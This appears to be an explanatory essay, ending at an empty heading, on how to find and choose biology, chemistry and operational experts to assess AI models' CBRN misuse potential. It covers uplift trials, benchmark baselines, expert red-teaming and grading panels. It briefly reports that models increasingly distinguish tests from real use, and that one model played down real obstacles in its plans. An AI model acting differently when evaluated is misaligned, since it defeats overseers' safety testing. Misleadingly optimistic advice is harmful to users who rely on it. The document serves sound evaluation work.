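# Finding and selecting experts outside machine learning to assess AI misuse in biology, chemistry and other dual-use fields

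## What domain experts do in an assessment of AI misuse

An assessment of AI misuse estimates how much an AI system would help someone who wants to do serious harm. AI companies run these assessments before they release a new model, and independent testing organisations run their own. The most serious cases involve chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Fields such as biology and chemistry are dual-use, meaning that their knowledge and tools can serve both beneficial work and serious harm. Laboratory methods that help a virologist study a disease could also help somebody spread one. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) point out that scientists can do almost all biological research at minimal risk to society. The concern is the few areas where an accident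 or deliberate misuse could harm the public on a large scale.

Much of the information an AI model can provide about these areas is already in textbooks or on the internet. So assessors try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the internet and other public tools alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, in which one group does a task with the AI system, another does the same task with only the internet, and researchers compare how well they do. Since the real task would be dangerous and possibly unlawful, researchers usually substitute a harmless one that requires similar skills.

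Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States ran a small study like this, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). The team recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and asked them to carry out a common procedure in biological research, getting a harmless bacterium to produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five had the internet and five had the internet plus OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the AI group finished the three days of work. Uplift would produce a difference in this direction, but a difference of two people doesn't prove it, and the team says the study was too small for statistics.

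Even this small study needed people who knew the field. Somebody had to pick a task that was safe but still resembled the work of concern, a technician had to check that the materials worked, and specialists stood by to help volunteers who got stuck. While the team was designing the study, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Anyone can catch that mistake, but many mistakes in biology and chemistry look fine to an outsider. That is the basic reason for bringing in domain experts, who have expertise in the field where the harm would occur rather than in machine learning.

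### The jobs

Experts do at least six different jobs in an assessment, and someone who is good at one may be poor at another.

Domain experts write test questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for AI companies, uses a Virology Capabilities Test of 322 questions, many of them about why a laboratory experiment has gone wrong. The questions cover methods with dual-use potential but leave out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. A writer without field knowledge couldn't tell what to leave out, and would probably write textbook questions, which mostly measure whether the textbook was in the model's training data. Experts can also supply material that no model has been trained on. According to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), OpenAI built one test from 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public,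 and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support.

Experts also sit the tests, which gives an expert baseline, the score against which assessors compare the model's. Without one, an outsider would read a mark of 58% as mediocre. On the virology test the average expert gets about 22%. (Baselines have faults of their own, partly because experts often answer only some of the questions.)

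Experts also probe the model, or "red team" it, by questioning it freely to find out what it can do. For an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, three SecureBio PhDs with a combined 36 years of laboratory work spent about 22 hours on this. In one exchange, the model received a set of samples and a research aim, and proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a real, unpublished follow-up study. A layperson would have found the experiments plausible but could not have told that they were remarkably good.

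Outsiders are just as likely to err in the other direction. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model in September 2026, describes a model that offered optimistic plans and played down real obstacles, but readily revised the plans when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge its advice tended to catch the errors, while others carried them forward. Anthropic's own science fellows found that they needed their subject knowledge just to phrase questions that got useful answers.

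The experts then grade the model. Anthropic's panel scored uplift from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that few experts could provide. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 3 means using it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist. Both look like fluent technical prose to a reader outside the field. The reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. They also disagreed. Two chemistry experts judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. With only three chemists, it's hard to know whether the model is uneven across chemistry or the chemists used the scale differently.

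Graders also have to know what counts as success at each step of a task, and even specialists can get this wrong. The clearest example comes from a much larger uplift trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In it, 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks on tasks that stand in for parts of virus research, half of them with AI models and half with only the internet. One task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a stock. By the original grading, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials had ordered correctly, yet only 12 finished the task. The problem therefore seemed to be the novices' laboratory technique rather than the advice they had received.

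For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks. Many participants had ordered several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones, so checking whether they had ordered the right material was the wrong measure, though a reasonable one. In the new count, 27 people had used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more had used the wrong method, so only 29 ever had a chance of succeeding.

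Some questions can't be tested, so assessors ask experts to estimate probabilities. People outside the field usually base their estimates on how the work goes when it succeeds, because that is what written protocols describe, and they don't know how often competent people fail. Experts' estimates can also be wrong. In a survey, domain experts and superforecasters (generalists with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) estimated that 27% of novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues would complete the core tasks with AI, and 12% without it. The actual results were 5.2% and 6.6%.

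Finally, experts advise on decisions, which may go beyond whether to release a model. In the novice trial, a board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts weighed the ethical risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could stand in for the rare specialists a team would need to develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. It decided that the model could not, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration and mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. Reasons like these come mostly from people who probed and graded the model. An outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with the conclusion but objects to how heavily it relies on subjective judgements from what may be fewer than ten experts.

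The most likely mistake for an adviser without field knowledge is to treat a good plan as the ability to carry it out. Pannu and colleagues note that a would-be attacker with a competent plan still needs sophisticated equipment, time and tacit knowledge.

### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and that written instructions do not convey. In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None managed it from written descriptions alone. The ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

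Experts on AI misuse disagree about how much the need for tacit knowledge protects us. If novices fail because their hands and eyes are untrained, a model that produces excellent text changes little. But novices may also fail for lack of advice that a patient expert could have given them, and a good AI model could come close to being that expert. Collins later distinguished tacit knowledge that is in the body, like a steady hand with a pipette, from knowledge that is tacit only because nobody has bothered, or wanted, to write it down. Two experts can therefore both say that "tacit knowledge is the barrier" and mean different things. Bengio and colleagues hold that AI systems can already provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, citing a study in which OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. That study tested troubleshooting on paper, which draws on the kind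 of tacit knowledge that a person can put into words.

The trial by Hong and colleagues offers some evidence for both camps. Access to AI made no significant difference to how many novices completed the core sequence, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if people learn sterile technique by watching it. But cell culture, which means keeping living cells healthy and growing, proved easier for beginners than the team had expected, given that scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor at the bench. It was completed by 55% of the internet group and 69% of the AI group, a gap that just missed statistical significance. Participants did far worse on the DNA task, which began with a choice they could make entirely on a screen.

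Rodriguez and colleagues base their argument on that last point. Of the 29 people who used the right pieces and the right method, 12 succeeded, so success at the hands-on step could have been as high as 41%. The models of mid-2025 had often given bad advice about which pieces and method to use, and the 2026 models they examined no longer made several of those mistakes. The 41% deserves some caution, since the people who chose well may also have been more careful workers. Still, the reanalysis weakens the claim that tacit knowledge alone explains the result, and it gives a reason to expect more uplift from newer models. I wouldn't conclude more than that, because nobody can tell from notebooks how the other participants would have done with good advice.

 

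### Doing the work and talking about it

Collins and his fellow sociologist Robert Evans distinguished two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work well enough to add to it. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk competently with the people who do that work, and it comes from spending a long time with them, even without doing the work oneself. In 2006, after decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, Collins tested his own interactional expertise. He and a physicist from the field answered the same technical questions in writing, and nine other specialists tried to identify the physicist. Seven couldn't decide and two chose Collins.

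An assessment can use both people who have practised in a field and people with interactional expertise, who can discuss the field fluently without having practised in it. Someone with interactional expertise can chair a panel, turn a policy question into one that a chemist can answer, and notice when two specialists are misunderstanding each other. Grading depends more on practical experience, because it is much easier to see that a yield figure is a guess after having measured yields. Interactional experts sound like practitioners, so conversation is a poor way to tell which kind of expert one has hired. A language model can sound like a practitioner too, because it has learned from text how specialists write.

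The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes a related hazard, epistemic trespassing, in which an expert in one field passes judgement in another where they lack expertise. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Ballantyne observes that trespassing is especially common on questions that need evidence or skills from several fields. Whether an AI system would help someone misuse biology is such a question. A machine learning researcher who declares from a test score that novices can now do dangerous laboratory work is trespassing, as is a virologist who declares that language models will never be able to help with it.

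It is less clear than it used to be how narrowly to define an expert's field. Anthropic reports an exercise in which five biologists, each working with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect a crop against a hypothetical plant disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists were still better at checking the model's work, and noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not flagged. Five teams are very few, but the result suggests that AI is helping generalists catch up with specialists faster in producing a plan than in judging one.

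### When the model outscores the experts

Models now score well above experts on written tests. GPT-5.5 scored 52% on the virology test in April 2026, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in September. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from December, gives a score of about 61% for OpenAI's latest flagship, excluding questions it refused to answer, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. But the same model did slightly worse than earlier ones on tests of molecular biology and of very rare specialist knowledge. There is less evidence for chemistry, which assessors have given less attention, but Bengio and colleagues find that the best models perform near or above expert level on a range of tests relevant to both biological and chemical weapons.

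Assessors learn less from knowledge-test scores now that models can outscore experts. When models trailed experts, a low score was some reassurance, but a model that beats every expert tested can still show weaknesses when experts talk to it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from the summer of 2026, describes such a model. The model scored above every human expert on all four knowledge tests. The organisation's biologists found that it gave experts meaningful uplift but still needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited.

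Measuring a model's score on a test is now easier than saying what the score means for a particular person with particular skills and equipment. Turner (2026), a researcher with about 15 years in and around biodefence, reviews how far the tests are from an estimate of real-world risk in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*. Bengio and colleagues can't say whether current evaluations overstate or understate the danger. They also report a continuing dispute over whether AI mainly makes skilled people more efficient or lets novices do things they could not do before. Assessors who expect the first effect will want to know what the model adds to a specialist's work, while those who expect the second will want to watch beginners at a lab bench.

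## Why most people called AI experts come from machine learning

In most surveys, an "AI expert" is someone who has recently published at a machine learning conference. The label is understandable, because machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, produced today's AI systems. But people can qualify without knowing any biology or chemistry, even though some of these surveys include questions about weapons.

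### Who gets invited

The practice goes back at least to 2016, when AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed authors at two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML. About 21% replied. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the researchers conceded that these authors represent machine learning rather than AI as a whole, and suggested adding people from robotics and the cognitive sciences. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a different team wrote to all 2,652 authors at the 2018 editions of both conferences.

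AI Impacts surveyed more widely in 2023, but only within AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes how the team collected about 21,800 names from the previous year's papers at six AI venues, found email addresses for most of them and offered $50 for a response. The team received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses.

Other researchers have used the same kind of list for quite different subjects. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) covers beliefs about whether AI could have experiences, a question as much for philosophers as for engineers. Its expert sample is 582 authors from leading machine learning conferences, 6.2% of those who received the invitation.

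Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, studied why AI experts differ so much about catastrophic risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, along with about 100 PhD students in machine learning, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge. To qualify, a person needed a year of postgraduate experience in a machine learning role or one accepted paper. He got 111 responses, a rate of about 10%, and two-thirds came from academic researchers in AI and related fields. A third of the respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. So having published a machine learning paper is weak evidence that someone knows much about AI safety, and no evidence that they know about pathogens.

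O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked which research on AI reliability and security deserves more money. They listed 105 research topics with example papers for each. They started by inviting each paper's first author. They sent 515 invitations, and 53 people rated at least one topic. Of the 43 who described their background, 84% chose machine learning or computer science and 7% chose public policy. The form also offered social sciences and humanities but no natural science, so a virologist would have had to choose "other".

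One of the topics, testing AI models for CBRN risks, ranked second of the 76 that had enough ratings to rank, but only three people rated it. On importance, two of them must have given it a 5 and one a 4. If one of the 5s had been a 3, the topic would have ranked fourteenth. The published results don't show whether any of the three had ever worked in biology, chemistry or nuclear science. O'Brien and colleagues warn that their sample is small and the ranking only directional, but a reader who sees only the top-five table could easily miss how much that warning matters for this topic.

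Some organisers define expertise more broadly. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States, drawn from authors and presenters at 21 conferences, and included people who study the business uses, social impacts and ethics of AI as well as its technology. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, chose 339 people from industry, academia and policy to make regular forecasts. These samples include more people who think about AI's effects on society, but the organisers still chose people for their work on AI and had no particular reason to include a chemist who knows how often a synthesis fails.

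### The 21% figure for weapons and cyberattacks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study comparing AI risks. The researchers recruited 272 experts in 37 countries and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Participants assessed 24 risks. For weapons and cyberattacks, they put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 21% on average, assuming that nobody adds new safeguards. Because that figure is alarming and easy to quote, it matters who the experts were and what they meant by it.

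Participants needed either two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory, a government AI agency or a policy think tank, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. All but three of the 272 met the job requirement. These rules would exclude a virologist with twenty years of laboratory experience and no work on AI, but admit an AI policy researcher with no such experience. Because participants declared their own expertise in each risk, that researcher could then rate the weapons category. On average, participants claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks. Some of that is reasonable, since privacy, fraud and AI security overlap, but eight is a lot on a list that also includes environmental harm, unemployment and the welfare of AI systems.

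Recruitment may also have favoured people who were already worried. The team sent 826 invitations to people in its database and to colleagues whom participants had nominated, and 163 (20%) led to completed surveys. Other participants came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form, so nobody can calculate an overall response rate. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than other experts, and that participants rated only the areas they worked on, where their concern may be highest.

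Only people who declared expertise in a risk rated its severity. Their number ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, and was 84 for the combined category of weapons and cyberattacks. Very little information is available about the training of those 84. The published table gives region, type of employer and gender for the whole panel, but not field of study. Universities employed the largest group, and only nine people came from leading AI companies. Many participants are also listed as co-authors of the study, and their affiliations are mostly universities, AI policy institutes, technology firms or "independent". Hardly any of these affiliations suggest work on biosecurity, chemistry or nuclear security. People with biology degrees may still work in such places, so the 84 may include some very well qualified people. They may equally be mostly cybersecurity specialists,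 since anyone who knew about malware could reasonably claim expertise in this category.

The bigger problem is the category, which combines malware, autonomous weapons, CBRN weapons and high-yield explosives, and covers both national weapons programmes and individuals misusing a chatbot. The definition of "catastrophic" is just as broad, covering more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or a power failure across several countries. The financial threshold was $10 billion in the pilot, but the team raised it because some risks already do that much damage every year, citing an estimate of the cost of cybercrime. One participant could therefore have arrived at 21% by thinking only about cyberattacks, while another was thinking about an engineered pandemic. Some of the danger from biological weapons also falls under a separate risk called "dangerous capabilities",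 which got an average of 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI helping to make such a weapon plausibly belongs in both.

The confidence interval around the 21% runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. It shows roughly how far the average might move if the team drew another set of similar people, but it doesn't cover mistakes that the whole group shares. If few of the 84 have laboratory experience, another 84 recruited in the same way would probably have little too, and the interval would be similar.

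The figure is still decent evidence of what people who work on AI risk believe. They put weapons and cyberattacks near the top of the list, and that category was the most common choice, at 27%, when all 272 participants named up to three risks that worried them most. They also expect precautions to help, since the average fell to 12% in a scenario where governments and companies take practical, affordable steps. The figure isn't an estimate of the chance of an AI-assisted biological or chemical attack, because nobody asked participants for that separately. It also doesn't measure how much uplift a particular model gives. Saeri and colleagues describe their numbers as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and point out that their participants have no track record as forecasters.

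### International advisory bodies

Governments get much of their advice on AI from the same community. The *International AI Safety Report* had 33 writers besides its chair, the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. The contributor list gives their institutions, mostly universities, AI research institutes and AI policy organisations, but not their disciplines. At least two, Nicole Wheeler and Richard Moulange, have worked on biosecurity. That is a small share of the team, but only one of the report's eight sections on risks covers biological and chemical risks.

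The review process brought in more subject expertise. Outside specialists read early drafts before the advisory panel did, and the informal reviewers included Jasper Götting and Seth Donoughe, who helped build SecureBio's virology test, so it would be unfair to judge the report's biology by its list of writers alone.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. Its open call sought people in core AI fields, applied AI (health, climate, social sciences and digital society), and areas such as ethics, governance and risk assessment, according to CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*.

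About 30 of the 40 people listed in the UN's *Panel Members* have made their careers in computer science, AI or data science, going by their short biographies. The others include two physicists, a philosopher, a journalist, an economist, a scholar of children's rights and a physician who now runs AI work at a health organisation. No biography mentions biosecurity, chemistry or weapons. The panel has a very broad remit, and weapons specialists were never an obvious priority for it. But its membership gives it no special authority on the biology involved in questions about AI and biological weapons.

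These bodies also share members. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, while Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers to the report and sit on the UN panel. Six of the report's writers and one member of the UN panel co-authored the Delphi study. Many of the study's co-authors were also participants in it. If AI-enabled weapons appear as a leading concern in all three sources, that agreement partly reflects the views of the same people.

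### What machine learning researchers can judge

Part of any question about AI misuse is about AI itself. Assessors need to know what next year's models will probably be able to do, whether someone could remove a model's safeguards, and whether a test result can be trusted. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A chemist on a grading panel would have little reason to suspect this. Domain experts also misjudge how fast AI will improve.

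It is less clear how well machine learning researchers can predict the future of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* argues that their familiarity with the technology puts them among the people best placed to make educated guesses about its future, but also reports signs that they are not accurate forecasters. Their answers varied widely and changed substantially with the wording of the question.

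Conference lists are convenient, and because researchers know whom they invited, they can calculate a response rate and compare the people who answered with those who didn't. After the 2016 survey, AI Impacts compared its respondents with a random sample of 399 people who had not replied, and found no sign of a large bias in the characteristics it measured. *Forecasting AI Progress* reported that its respondents had somewhat less-cited work than nonrespondents and were more likely to be academics. Nobody publishes a comparable list of people who can judge whether an AI model would help someone make a chemical weapon. Many of them work in government or industry and publish little, so finding them takes much longer than copying names from conference proceedings.

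None of this makes a machine learning researcher a good judge of whether an experiment would work, and asking more of them doesn't help. Averaging many guesses works when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. People who share a gap in their knowledge tend to err in the same direction. One molecular biologist with the notebooks from the novice trial could find out that many participants had used the wrong DNA, which a thousand machine learning researchers probably couldn't learn from the completion rates alone.

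Survey organisers could easily fix some of this. They could ask participants what they trained in and how long they have practised it, report the answers by group, and ask about biological weapons and malware separately. O'Brien and colleagues already suggest recording respondents' areas of expertise and using them in the analysis, and Saeri and colleagues suggest looking more closely at differences within their most serious categories. With that information, a reader of the Delphi study could check whether the biologists among the 84, if there were any, gave roughly the same probability as everyone else.

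## Deciding which kinds of expertise a question needs

Asking about biological weapons separately from malware helps, but "Would this AI model help someone make a biological weapon?" still combines several questions. The answer depends on whether the model's advice is correct, whether the person could follow it, whether anybody would notice, and how much harm would result. A virologist may be able to judge whether the advice is correct without knowing how police detect a plot. So before looking for experts, an organiser should list these judgements and write a role profile for each, stating the knowledge and experience that one seat on the panel requires.

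### Breaking up the question

Some of the most detailed instructions for deciding which expertise a question needs come from food safety. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which often has to estimate risks from very little data, published its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* in 2014. In an invented example from the manual, border inspectors find bacteria in an imported food, and the authority wants to know how contaminated the food will be when it reaches a customer. It can measure contamination at the border and look up how the bacteria grow in a laboratory, but it has no data on what happens during the journey, so it needs experts only for that part.

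In the example, the organisers decide that people who handle the food know more about the missing number than microbiologists do, because so much depends on the time and temperature of the journey. They also reword the question to ask what the contamination level will be when a shipment reaches the customer, given its level on arrival, instead of asking for a growth rate. A food inspector has seen measurements like that. The importer on the panel knows about transport but may never have measured bacteria, so the importer advises the others and need not give a number.

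An assessor of AI misuse can split a quantity into parts that experts find easier to judge. A laboratory instructor may have no idea how much uplift a model provides, but could estimate how many of 100 first-year students would finish a harmless procedure with a given set of instructions. *Review of SEE guidelines* compares manuals on structured expert elicitation, which uses a fixed procedure to get numerical judgements from experts. Several of those manuals recommend splitting quantities in this way.

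In AI misuse, the parts usually form a chain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm when one does. Every stage of an attempt has to succeed, so the chance of success is the product of the probabilities for each stage, each assuming that the earlier stages worked. The paper gives numbers for cyberattacks but no usable number for biology, where the evidence was too thin. Even without numbers, the model is a good guide to recruitment. Intelligence analysts know most about the number of attempts, scientists and police officers about the chance of success, and public health specialists about the harm.

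Few organisers can afford a full panel for every part of a question. EFSA recommends making a rough estimate of each quantity, with a margin of error, and then checking how much the final answer changes when one quantity varies and the others stay fixed. As an invented example, suppose the first estimates are 5% to 15% for the chance that the science works and 60% to 80% for the chance that nobody notices. At the middle values, 10% and 70%, the attempt has a 7% chance of success. Varying the scientific estimate across its range changes that figure from 3.5% to 10.5%, while varying the other estimate changes it only from 6% to 8%, so this organiser should spend the money on scientists.

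### Role profiles and empty seats

EFSA's profiles separate essential knowledge from desirable knowledge. The ability to express a judgement as a probability, for example, is desirable rather than essential because organisers can teach it. Each profile also lists the evidence of expertise a candidate should have, such as five years of inspecting the food in question or comparable experience. A profile should be detailed enough to guide a search, but not so narrow that it excludes too many people.

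The panel member who judges whether beginners could follow a model's laboratory advice might need several recent years at the bench and experience teaching beginners. Familiarity with AI models would be desirable but not essential. These requirements could admit a laboratory manager without a PhD and would exclude an eminent professor who hasn't done laboratory work for twenty years.

Once an organiser has the profiles, a table of judgements against kinds of expertise makes the gaps easy to see. The last row counts the members of an imaginary panel of four virologists and two machine learning researchers.

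| Judgement | Bench science | Production | Weapons programmes | Policing and intelligence | Public health | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model's scientific advice correct? | Essential | Desirable | | | | |
| Could a beginner do the laboratory work? | Essential | Desirable | Desirable | | | |
| Would it work beyond a small laboratory test? | Desirable | Essential | Desirable | | | |
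| Would anyone notice and step in? | | | Desirable | Essential | Desirable | |
| How much harm would follow? | | | Essential | | Essential | |
| How much of this help could a user actually get from the model? | Desirable | | | | | Essential |
| **People on the imaginary panel** | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

This panel has six experts but nobody for four of the six columns. One person can sometimes fill two columns, although few people know both a dual-use field and AI. The organiser can either recruit people for the empty columns or ask a narrower question. These six people could judge whether the model's advice is correct, but they shouldn't give a numerical estimate of the chance of a successful attack.

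*Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, a 2026 Delphi study of synthetic biology and AI, recruited biosafety and biosecurity specialists from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. It deliberately left out specialists in the technologies under discussion because its focus was biosecurity, and it names this choice among its limitations. Such a panel can say a lot about oversight but is less well placed to judge what the technologies will soon be able to do.

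The policing and intelligence column is easy to forget when everyone calls the subject "biology". *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) argues that important parts of a biological threat aren't biological, and that they interact with the science in ways that aren't obvious. The paper also notes that, to the team's knowledge, nobody who writes tests of AI models has planned or carried out a biological attack. Test writers are therefore reasoning from past cases, which is a good reason to include someone who has studied those cases closely.

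### How Amazon and Nemesys chose their graders

Gary Ackerman and Brandon Behlendorf work at Nemesys Insights, a company that later joined Amazon in a large study with separate panels for the science and for everything else. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report that 527 non-experts wrote attack plans but carried out no part of them. Some had only the internet, some had an unreleased AI model from the start, and some wrote a plan with the internet and then revised it with the model.

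Technical experts graded whether the science in the plans would work, and operational experts graded whether an attacker could carry out the rest without anyone stopping them. To qualify, a candidate needed to meet only one of the three criteria in the relevant row below.

| Type of expert | Academic route | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | A PhD in the relevant field, finished or at an advanced stage | Specific expertise in CBRN weapons; or, for radiological and nuclear plans, decades in technical roles at a nuclear reactor |
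| Operational | A PhD on the tactics of terrorists, organised criminals or other violent groups, finished or at an advanced stage | Substantial peer-reviewed work on the subject; or significant experience (typically ten years or more) in related military, intelligence or police roles |

These criteria are fairly loose. They would allow a biological panel made up of twelve doctoral students in biology, and they treat an academic who studies terrorism the same as a detective who has investigated it. They also don't specifically provide for people who work in production or public health, even though the graders had to estimate the chance of mass casualties, which depends partly on how doctors and health agencies respond.

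Sixty-seven people filled 78 expert seats. Of the seats, 46 were technical, with 12 each for chemistry and biology and 11 each for radiological and nuclear plans. The other 32 went to operational experts who worked across the fields. Gupta and colleagues explain that the radiological and nuclear technical experts were largely the same people, and the totals match if all 11 held both seats.

The graders didn't know whether a plan's writer had used the AI model, and facilitators first removed any passage that gave it away. Two technical and two operational experts then rated each plan independently. If their ratings were 3 or more points apart on an 11-point scale, or 30 or more percentage points apart on a probability, the organisers called in an adjudicator of the relevant kind. Each plan therefore received four to six ratings, which the researchers averaged.

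The 30-point rule catches few disagreements about small probabilities. One expert could say 1% and another 25% without anyone calling an adjudicator. The workload was also heavy. The non-experts produced about 180 biological plans, so each of the 12 technical experts would have had to rate about 30, even if they shared the work equally and no plan needed adjudication.

Two experts of each kind is not many, given how much specialists disagree. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025), 18 experienced reviewers rated the risk of student projects. Eight to eleven of them assessed each project, and on some projects their ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Averaging over many plans evens out some of this disagreement, but the average still depends on which 12 people are on the panel.

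### The same plans, two different answers

Each group graded the parts of a plan that it knew about. Both groups also answered the same questions about the plan as a whole, which allows a direct comparison. Gupta and colleagues averaged the answers for plans that people had written or revised with the model, and compared these averages with thresholds based on how often real plots had got that far.

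| Estimate for the whole plan | Technical experts | Operational experts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, delivery | 11% | 23% | 55% |
| Chemical, mass casualties | 11% | 19% | 3% |
| Biological, delivery | 7% | 25% | 26% |
| Biological, mass casualties | 2.6% | 19.6% | 4% |
| Radiological, delivery | 23% | 25% | 7% |
| Radiological, mass casualties | 21% | 21% | 2% |
| Nuclear, overall success | 8% | 14% | 17% |

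On the biological plans, technical experts put the chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, below the 4% threshold, while operational experts put it at 19.6%, far above it. In the other six rows, both groups' estimates were on the same side of the threshold.

The researchers count a threshold as crossed only if the lower of the two averages reaches it, so they recorded the biological plans as below the threshold. Using the higher average wouldn't have changed their overall verdict on biology. Both groups scored delivery below the threshold, although the operational experts' score was only one point under. More importantly, a separate comparison with internet-only plans had found no material uplift in biology. The percentages in the table measure how good the AI-assisted plans looked, and some of that quality would have been there without the model.

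One likely reason the groups disagreed so much is that experts notice the obstacles in their own field and underrate the ones outside it. The operational experts put the chance of mass casualties at 19%, 19.6% and 21% for chemical, biological and radiological plans, while the technical experts' answers ranged from 2.6% to 21%. The operational experts' estimates were probably so similar because they couldn't see the scientific differences between the weapons, though three such different kinds of weapon may be about equally likely to work.

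The historical record also suggests that the operational experts were too pessimistic about biology. Dividing their 19.6% by their 25% implies that nearly four in five successful deliveries would cause mass casualties, which the study defines as at least 100. In the database behind the thresholds, 23 biological plots led to the use of an agent, and none caused 100 casualties. Those attackers didn't have today's AI models, but the study found no material uplift from them in biology.

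The threshold is also weakly supported. No biological plot had reached 100 casualties, so Gupta and colleagues based the 4% on four plots that had caused at least 10. Both groups would have been above the threshold on biology if it had been 2%, as it was for radiological plans.

### Should assessors take the lower figure?

The best argument for taking the lower figure works only if each group estimated just its own half of the plan, but both groups were told to assess the plan "in its entirety". The argument is that an attack needs both the science and the operation to work, so it can't be more likely than the less likely of the two. If the science has a 3% chance of working and the operation has a 20% chance, the chance of both is at most 3%.

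There is still a weaker argument for favoring the lower estimate. If each group overlooks obstacles in the other's field, both estimates will tend to be too high, so the lower one will be closer to the truth. The pattern in the operational experts' answers somewhat supports this.

The rule works badly if both groups are estimating the whole risk. Suppose the true chance is 5%, and each group is independently equally likely to say 3% or 7%. The lower answer will be 3% three times out of four, so the rule will usually miss a risk that is above a 4% threshold. It also lets either group cancel the other's warning. Before an AI model is released, missing a real danger is normally much worse than ordering an unnecessary check. The simple average of the two biological figures is 11.1%, well above the threshold.

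So the lower figure may be the better estimate here, but using the lower figure would be a poor rule for a safety test. It would be better to ask each group only about the part it knows and multiply the results. Gupta and colleagues had already collected most of the data this requires, because graders rated each stage separately and technical experts were told to assume that the earlier stages had succeeded. But multiplying compounds small errors over a long chain. Six stages with an 80% chance each give 26% overall, while six at 70% give 12%. Whatever rule assessors choose, they should publish both groups' figures, as this study does. A sevenfold gap is a good reason for the groups to compare their assumptions before anyone relies on a single number.

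### Two reports from 2025

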